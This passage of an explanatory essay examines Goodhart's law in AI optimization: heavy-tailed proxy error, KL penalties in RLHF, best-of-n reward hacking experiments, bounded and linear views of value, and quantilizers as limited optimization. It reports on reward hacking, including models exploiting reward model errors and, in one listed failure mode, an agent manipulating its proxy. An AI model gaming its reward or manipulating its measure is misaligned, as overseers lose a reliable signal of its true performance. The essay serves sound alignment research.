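| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |

The proxy in the last column is more accurate because it measures the best and worst options perfectly. It does better under mild selection but much worse under strong selection. To score above 10, an excellent option must be worth more than 10, while a mediocre one needs an error of 9 or 10, about five standard deviations. At that threshold, mediocre options with errors that large outnumber excellent ones by more than 10¹⁶ to one. As selection gets stronger, average V tends to 1, because the mediocre options with the highest V need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to zero. Either way, it doesn't grow without limit as it does in the other column. With independent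 error, strong selection works only because the proxy overrates excellent options as often as mediocre ones.

Choosing options with high scores can also be worse than choosing at random. Suppose half of all options have V = 1 and a normal error with standard deviation 1, while the rest have V = 0 and a normal error with standard deviation 2. Options with V = 1 make up 62% of those that score above 1, 25% of those above 3 and only 0.5% of those above 5.

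Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for normal errors and bounded values. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the chosen options approaches whichever level of value has the most variable errors. This happens because, at a score of s, a wider spread of errors gives an advantage that grows with s², while extra value gives one that grows only with s. They also simulated choosing the highest-scoring of up to 512 options. In four of six cases where worse options had more variable errors, average value eventually fell as options were added, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random choice. The proxy could fail in this way even when it ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

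### Errors that rise or fall with value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. In the first, value and error are both normal and may be correlated. If value has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average V of options scoring above a high threshold t is approximately

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, this is 0.8t if value and error are uncorrelated, 0.69t if c is 1.5, and 1.25t if c is −1.5. The negative covariance raises the figure because the proxy underrates good options, so an option with a high score is usually better than its score suggests.

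Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error, which keeps a + c positive. Without that assumption, the average V can fall without limit as selection gets stronger. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the average V is −0.25t. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with value in the whole pool, so an ordinary random sample would be enough to detect the problem.

Their other case combines light-tailed value with heavy-tailed error. Value V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and for x above 1, the chance that an option's error exceeds x is e^(−V(xᵏ − 1)). Across the whole pool, errors follow a Pareto distribution with exponent k, but large errors happen almost only to nearly worthless options. Selecting strongly on the proxy therefore drives the average V towards zero, the lowest possible value, instead of back to the pool's average of 1.

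When the error has a lighter tail, the harm appears at a lower threshold, but it is no greater if selection keeps the same fraction of options. At a threshold of 100, the average V is about 0.0001 if the exponent is 2 and 0.000001 if it is 3. When large errors are rarer, an option must be closer to worthless to have one. But a threshold of 100 also keeps fewer options when the exponent is 3, one in a million compared with one in 10,000. If selection keeps one option in a million in both cases, the average V is about 0.000001 in both.

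Majka and El-Mhamdi don't cover heavy-tailed value, the case that matters most on a linear view. In a comment on the online essay *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader expected both value and error to have very heavy tails and concluded that almost any outcome is possible without independence. That is true if we know only the tails, so to make a prediction we also need to know what the options with extreme errors are like.

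### Penalties for straying from a base model

AI developers rarely optimize by setting a threshold. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the scores are imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the *base model*, the language model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

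D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model produce output y. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the models behave identically, and large if the new model often produces outputs that the base model almost never would.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when scores are heavy-tailed. Some model can then have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model's scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and minimum 1, so the average is 1.5. The base model scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Suppose a new model does so once in 10,000 outputs and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score is about 150, and its divergence is 0.003 nats. Another model could score above a billion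 once in 10 million outputs. Its average would be the same, but its divergence would be about 700 times smaller. If the base model's scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

If true value has a light tail, a tiny divergence also keeps the new model's average value almost the same as the base model's. The high score then comes entirely from error, which is catastrophic Goodhart again. This holds even if error depends on value. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that if value has a heavy tail, this outcome isn't guaranteed, and average value could even fall without limit.

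The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty rate, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, and value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. To make its exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, a model must either use them less often or let the quality of its other outputs fall. Once exploits provide most of the score, letting quality fall lowers the score much less.

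Penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead would help in the Pareto example. This divergence is the average of (P(y)/Q(y))² over the base model's outputs, minus 1. It is about 10¹⁰ for the first of the two models above and 10¹³ for the second. In general, the average error can't rise by more than its standard deviation under the base model times the square root of this divergence. This limit gives no protection if the error's variance is infinite, as it is for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less.

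Developers could also cap the score, but a cap creates a new error if true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. If its reward for profit has a cap and a floor, it has no incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from enormous ones.

### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues then had two open reward models from 2023 score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). One model had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

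Random samples seldom include the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one it found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and Llama would almost never produce it. Making Llama produce it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13 nats. The same divergence would be enough to restrict Llama to the highest-scoring one or two in a million of its usual texts.

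Kwa and colleagues conclude that these reward models' scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. But their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The finding also covers only two small models, and later reward models could behave differently.

Even then, light tails didn't guarantee good results. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong optimization against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, as judged by a larger reward model. Independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depended on quality. The features that earned unjustified reward may also have made the outputs worse.

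### Choosing the best of n answers

Researchers have since tested this more directly by having a language model write n answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. This limits optimization because every answer comes from the base model. The distribution of selected answers can diverge from the base model's by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,024.

The procedure uses only the order of the scores. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at position u in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

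∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Rescaling the scores to give them a lighter or heavier tail therefore doesn't change which answers are chosen. Their quality depends on how quality changes near the top of the ranking. With n = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1%, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still lead to bad choices.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) say that as n grows, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that it never changes direction more than once, but Gui and colleagues show only that it changes direction no more often than Q(u) does. The journal from the previous section is a counterexample to the stronger claim. If the journal accepts the best-graded of n papers, the chance that this paper deserves an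 A− is 48% for n = 17, 45% for n = 37 and 64% for n = 100. An editor who stopped increasing n when the chance first fell would therefore miss the later gain.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy accurate except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, always taking the top scorer eventually lowered quality as the number of responses compared grew. From about 50 responses, a softer rule that sometimes chooses lower-scoring ones gave about 10% higher average quality. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for true quality, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and the softer rule kept it near its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with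 true quality, not selecting at all worked best. Choosing the right degree of softness required scores from the larger model.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the degree of caution for each prompt using only the proxy scores. They tested three language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with four reward models and n up to 1,024, and a fourth language model on a test of human preferences. As n grew, taking the top scorer usually improved the answers at first and then made them worse. A more cautious rule, which makes an answer's chance of being chosen proportional to its score, avoided the decline, but its answers soon stopped improving. The adaptive rule reached higher quality than the cautious one without the later decline.

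Hsu and colleagues say heavy tails are a reason for caution, but they use the term for scores that cluster near a fixed maximum. Bounded scores are light-tailed by the standard definition, so these results aren't evidence of heavy-tailed error.

Gui and colleagues first checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, with n up to 512. Under the main assumptions, quality eventually declined in every setting where errors followed quite heavy-tailed Student's t distributions, with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually return to the average of the pool.

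They then used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the answers the reward model ranked in the top eighth were worse than the average answer. For the reward model Eurus, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. For three others, accuracy fell from the start. Taking the best of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. Starling-7B is the same size as the Starling model whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normal.

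In a separate test with up to 256 answers per mathematics problem, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline when reward models were given both question and answer. When one reward model, Tulu, was given only the answers, its accuracy peaked at 4 answers per problem and was 6 points lower at 256. Giving it only the answers resembles Kosoy's unfamiliar conditions, but hiding the question while keeping the usual format caused no clear decline, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

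Gui and colleagues also tested a way to prevent such failures. They used half of the questions to check whether the top eighth of the ranking was worse than average, and lowered n if it was. On the other half, the method raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. The check predicted very well where a lower n would help, but so did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers. The spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor.

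Training can change a model in ways that selection can't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model of reinforcement learning and find that some scoring errors help. If a mediocre output is more probable than the best one, training can get stuck on it for a long time, so scoring it too low speeds up improvement. Errors on outputs that the base model almost never produces barely affect training at first. But the proof guarantees this only for outputs below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues, so it offers little reassurance about very strong optimization.

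### From test answers to whole futures

These experiments show that light-tailed scores don't guarantee good choices, and that a reward model can work well on one task and do harm on another. An AI system that judges everyday moral questions well could likewise be a poor judge of radically unfamiliar futures.

They provide much less evidence about whether optimizing a proxy for moral value would go well. In most of the tests, true quality was a correct answer or working code, worth either 0 or 1. Even a perfect record on such tasks would be no evidence about errors when some outcomes are worth a million times as much as others. In the tests of human preferences, a second reward model stood in for true quality, so any error the two models shared would have gone unnoticed.

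The numbers of options were also small. If someone drew 32 futures at random, the chance that at least one would be as good as a best feasible future (the 99.99th percentile) would be 0.3%. With 1,024 draws, it would be 10%. A fault that affects only the top millionth of a ranking can change the average result by at most 0.003% of the full range of quality with 32 draws, and by at most 63% with a million. Gui and colleagues therefore warn that no finite set of options can show what happens when the number of draws is larger than the set.

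Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimizing a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful, so developers must limit how far they optimize. They also think strong optimization would plausibly reduce true value by default. The experiments give only weak support for the second claim, since most of the 65 combinations showed no sign of harm up to n = 32. The first claim is more persuasive for moral value than for code or mathematics, because nobody has a set of futures whose value is already known. Khalaf and colleagues could find the turning point, and Gui and colleagues could set useful limits on n, because they had answers whose quality they could check.

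## What each view of value implies for optimizing a proxy

Someone who optimizes a proxy can measure the result by its gain over an ordinary option, chosen without optimizing, or by its share of the best attainable value. A result can be good by the first measure and poor by the second. For example, a donor who finds a charity 50 times as good as the median has gained a great deal, but if another available charity was 10,000 times as good as the median, the donor has missed 99.5% of the attainable value.

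### Choosing among a million options

Suppose someone is choosing among a million options. The logarithm of each option's value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the median option is worth 1. Each option's score is its value multiplied by an independent error factor with the same distribution, and the person takes the option with the highest score.

The logarithm of a score is the sum of the logarithms of value and error, which are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, s. The sum therefore has a standard deviation of s√2. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the logarithm of the highest score is about 6.88s. Value contributes half of this on average, or 3.44s, so the option with the highest score is typically worth about e^(3.44s). The most valuable option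 has a log value of about 4.86s, so the highest-scoring option is typically worth about e^(−1.42s) times as much.

The last column applies the bounded function v/(1+v) to the same picks.

| Spread s | Typical pick relative to the median option | Share of the best, linear value | Share of the best, v/(1+v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 times | 49% | 92% |
| 1 | 31 times | 24% | 98% |
| 3 | 30,000 times | 1.4% | 99.997% |

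On the linear view, a wider spread makes the gain larger but the share of the possible value captured smaller. On the bounded view, the share is high but the gain is always modest, because the median option is already worth 0.5 and nothing is worth more than 1. With s at 1, the same choice multiplies value by 31 on the linear view but misses three quarters of what was possible. On the bounded view, it nearly doubles value and misses 2%.

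These are typical results, but a linear view ranks prospects by their averages. With s at 3, the average pick is worth about 340,000, or 11% of the average best option's value of about 3.1 million. Rare, very lucky picks account for the difference between the typical and average results.

Searching more options can also improve the result by one yardstick and worsen it by another. With s at 1, searching a billion options instead of a million raises the typical pick from 31 to about 74 times the median, but its share of the best option's value falls to 17%, because the best option's value grows by a larger factor. Halving the spread of the error while still searching a million options raises the typical pick to about 77 times the median and its share to roughly 60%.

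### How accurate the proxy has to be

Most errors in a proxy matter little if value has a low ceiling and bads are subtracted from goods before the curve is applied. Forethought points out that on a bounded view, scale can make up for inefficiency. Suppose a flawed proxy leads a civilisation to use all 10²² reachable stars but produce only one ten-billionth as much good as ideal use would. That is still as much good as a trillion ideal star systems would produce. On the curve x/(1+x), where x is the good produced, measured in ideal star systems, the resulting value is within a trillionth of the maximum. On a linear view, it is only a ten-billionth of what was possible.

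If goods and bads have separate ceilings, the proxy can be rough about goods but must be extremely accurate about bads. Suppose one star system in a million would become a dystopia without intervention, and inspectors detect and prevent all but one in a billion of these cases. About ten million dystopias remain among 10²² systems. If each is as bad as a good system is good, the total bad is so close to its ceiling that the whole civilisation is worth about 10⁻⁷. On the linear view, the same mistakes reduce the value by only about two parts in 10¹⁵.

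No training method is likely to achieve such accuracy. Maier and colleagues argue that approximation, estimation and optimization errors make trained AI systems deviate from their intended objective, however well developers specify it. But on a view with separate ceilings, a civilisation could protect itself by staying small. With the same inspectors, a civilisation that stopped at 30 million stars would have about a one-in-30-million chance of containing any dystopia, and its goods would already be worth more than 0.9999999.

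A ceiling on value doesn't help if nearly all the outcomes an optimizer might choose are bad or worthless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI system whose outcomes have a true value between −1 and 1. They compare a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and do no harm, with a very capable robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective, which may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two robots' levels of performance.

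Marklund and colleagues then prove a minimum for how much information about true value a proxy must contain for a fully capable optimizer to stay above the threshold. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes the proxy must cover before one of them turns out to be attainable. If the threshold is 0.5, maximizing a random objective achieves about 0.01, and any given outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They expect realistic cases to require far more, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

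The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no evidence about a nearly identical one. Another version of the proof covers outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group reveals nothing about the others. Moral judgement depends heavily on generalizing from familiar cases, so the result is better evidence about what could go wrong than about how much information people would need in practice.

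### Whether value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) gives the best-known argument that small mistakes would be ruinous. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He imagines three minds, each lacking just one human value. The first has no sense of boredom and replays a single excellent experience forever. The second cares about the feeling of discovery or love, but not about whether anything real lies behind it. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky allows that some values could be missing without ruining the future, but he thinks there is more than one whose absence alone would ruin it.

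These cases depend on different assumptions about value. The third requires only that nothing has value without consciousness, which many views share. The second requires that contact with reality is also essential, which hedonists deny. The first requires that repetition loses value, as it does on MacAskill's saturation view. On a linear view that counts only happiness, endless repetition of the best experience would be close to ideal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), notes that some of his friends hold such views. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are specific kinds of small difference, so they don't show that every small difference is disastrous.

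Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument. Extreme optimization searches a vast space of unfamiliar options, where a slightly wrong measure may no longer correlate with true value. The option with the highest score would then be no better, on average, than one chosen at random from that space, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

The argument claims that strong selection loses its gain, as in catastrophic Goodhart, and that the average option in the pool is worthless. The second claim depends on the pool. In the example with a million options and s at 1, if selection failed completely, the expected result would be the pool's average value, which is about 1% of the best option's value on the linear view but half of the maximum on the bounded one. If the pool consists of futures that people might plausibly bring about, a failure of selection needn't be a disaster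 on a view in which most such futures are good. Carlsmith himself says the argument isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

He also points out that the argument applies to people as much as to machines, for example to two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness. Anyone who accepts it therefore needs some reason to expect that people's values will agree more closely after reflection, or that limited resources will satisfy them.

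*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that every mistaken goal is dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may differ between goals. The second is that a single amount is dangerous for every mistaken goal. Under the first claim, a nearly correct proxy could still be safe at any physically possible level of optimization. The second rules this out and is much harder to defend.

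The essay *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once they are fully spelled out in the objective, and fragile only in their initial definition. How robust they are depends on the returns to resources. Suppose good A is worth five times as much as good B, but the proxy counts B ten times too heavily. If each good's value grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, maximizing the proxy still achieves 61% of the possible value. If value grows in proportion to resources, maximizing the proxy puts all resources into B and achieves only 20%.

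Values that an objective omits may also survive if they are useful for something it includes. A reader of the same essay pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to. But usefulness stops protecting these values once something else serves the purpose better.

Rewarding useful things for their own sake is also risky, because an agent may pursue them instead of the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a reward of M but commits the agent to a long wait in an ordinary state afterwards. If the proxy also gives M/20 for every step spent at an intermediate goal, the best policy by the proxy is to stay there for ever. If each visit to the final goal took 1,000 steps, for instance, it would average only M/1,000 per step. A civilisation that valued acquiring resources even slightly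 for its own sake might similarly never use them.

### Attributes left out of the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that maximizes a proxy based on only some of the attributes people value. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could have been used to raise the proxy score.

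Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and none can fall below zero. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally by lowering the other two equally, total value rises from 16 to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero, which is worse than not optimizing but still 71% of the maximum.

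How much value is lost when a proxy omits an attribute depends on how the attributes combine. In the next table, a civilisation has 100 units of resources to divide among four goods. The proxy omits one good, so the civilisation divides all its resources equally among the other three.

| How the goods combine | Share of the best attainable value |
|---|---|
| Added, with equal value per unit | 100% |
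| Added, with diminishing returns to each (square roots) | 87% |
| Added, but the omitted good is worth 1,000 times as much per unit | 0.1% |
| Multiplied together | 0% |

The third row is the main danger on a linear view with heavy tails, because a proxy that misses the best use of resources misses nearly all the value. The fourth row matches Yudkowsky's cases, in which losing one value makes the rest worthless.

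None of these rows is worse than an empty world, because the omitted good can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. The lower limit on some omitted attribute must be low enough, and going too far in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy the second condition. For example, suppose there are four attributes whose levels can be negative but must add up to 4, and an attribute at level x contributes 1 − e^(−x) to the total value. The best total is 2.5, with every attribute at 1. If the proxy omits one attribute and optimization drives it down to −5, the total is about −145. At −10, it is about −22,000.

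Each attribute in this example has a ceiling but no floor, as value does on some of the moral views already discussed. On such a view, optimizing a proxy that leaves out suffering could do far more harm than optimizing one that leaves out some kind of happiness. The theorem's conditions fail if all four attributes add the same fixed amount of value per unit of resources, because moving resources between them then leaves total value unchanged.

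### If value is as heavy-tailed as its error

Someone with a linear view of value could reply to these warnings that value may be as heavy-tailed as the proxy's error. In that case, optimizing the proxy could have almost any result, depending on how value and error are related.

The example with a million options supports this. An option's error is its score minus its value, as in the tail theorems. With s at 1, the error has a heavier tail than value, but selection still finds an option worth 31 times the median, because the largest errors belong mostly to very good options. The same values and errors can give much worse results if they are matched differently. If the errors were shuffled at random among the options, the highest score would still be nearly 1,000, but the option with that score would typically be no better than the median. If the largest errors went to the worst options,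 the selected option would be almost worthless.

It is hard to say which case resembles a choice between futures. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so both value and error would vary more among them. However, some excellent plans may be unusually easy to evaluate, just as a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, though few claims about what makes a future good can be checked like that.

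Someone who thinks value is bounded can't give this reply, but they also need it less, provided the pool contains plenty of good options and no terrible ones.

### What limited optimization protects and gives up

The multiplicative errors in the example are a mild form of proxy failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways proxies fail, which tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger. First, a high score partly reflects luck. Second, raising the proxy may not advance the goal, because the two were correlated but lacked the right causal link. Third, the correlation may not hold among extreme options. Fourth, an intelligent agent may manipulate the proxy. A proxy that passes every test under weak optimization can therefore fail under strong optimization, which is the main reason to limit how hard one optimizes.

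Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple method called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and chooses at random from, say, the top 10%. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected unforeseen harm is at most ten times that of acting ordinarily. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score on the proxy.

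How much value this protection gives up depends on the view of value. In the example with s at 1, choosing at random from the top 1% typically yields an option worth 6.5 times the median instead of 31 times. That lowers the option's value from 24% to 5% of the best option's on the linear view, but only from 98% to 87% on the bounded view.

Suppose there is some chance that ten more options have faults that give them the highest scores. If they do, taking the top score always selects a faulty option, while choosing from the top 1% does so only one time in 1,000. The table shows how likely these faults must be before choosing from the top 1% has the higher expected value. For bad outcomes, harm counts in full under the second view, and the third view uses a mirror image of its curve for good outcomes.

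| View of value | Average without faults: top score | Average without faults: top 1% | Break-even chance if faulty options are worth 0 | Break-even chance if they are worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41 | 8.7 | 79% | 3% |
| Ceiling, no floor | 0.96 | 0.85 | 12% | 0.01% |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.96 | 0.85 | 12% | 6% |

If the worst result is an empty world, someone with a linear view should accept a large risk of failure for the best options. With s at 3, the break-even chance of failure is about 99%. But if the faults could produce something far worse than nothing, even the linear view favours restraint when the chance of failure is fairly low, and a view that limits how good outcomes can be, but not how bad, almost always favours it. In this example, how bad the worst outcomes can be matters more than where the upper limit on value is set.

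The guarantee weakens when choices are repeated. Someone who makes 1,000 such choices, each with a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. They also do poorly if ordinary actions often lead to extremely good or bad results, and their results depend on the starting distribution. Nobody has a distribution of ordinary whole futures that is known to be safe. Even with a perfect ranking, choosing at random from the best 1% of futures would select a best feasible future (one at or above the 99.99th percentile) only 1% of the time. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

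Marklund and colleagues prove that moderate optimization can do better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit, however small, on how much information a proxy may contain about true value, there is a proxy within that limit and a degree of optimization that together beat the best uninformed policy. This holds as long as some of the equally promising uninformed policies are better than others. The result is encouraging, but the proof establishes only that such a combination exists, not how much to optimize a given proxy, and the improvement could be very small.

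*AISC team report* observes that people whose beliefs about true value are well calibrated don't need to limit optimization. They should just maximize expected value. In the example with s at 1, they would know that a score of nearly 1,000 usually means a value of about 31, so they would prefer an option whose value they knew for certain to be 100. The reason for restraint is that we suspect our estimates of our own errors are wrong too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth therefore treats harmful proxies as a problem for applying decision theory, since people who use it usually have only a simplified measure of what they care about.

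Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour changing the proxy as the world changes. In their model, optimization that wastes no resources improves true value for a while if the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. People can then stop and choose a new proxy before the omitted attributes fall too far. If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeatedly trading the least important attribute for the most important one leads to the best attainable state. This avoids the loss of value that restraint usually brings, but it requires people to notice the damage in time and still be able to correct it.

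Decisions about space might not allow such corrections. Forethought thinks the first wave of settlement could permanently determine who controls nearly all reachable resources, which is a reason to postpone settlement until people have better measures of value. Waiting loses little value even on a linear view, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. In the example with a million options, halving the error raised the share of the best attainable value from 24% to about 60%. So if humanity can wait safely, someone with a linear view has a much stronger reason to improve the proxy first than to start optimizing early.
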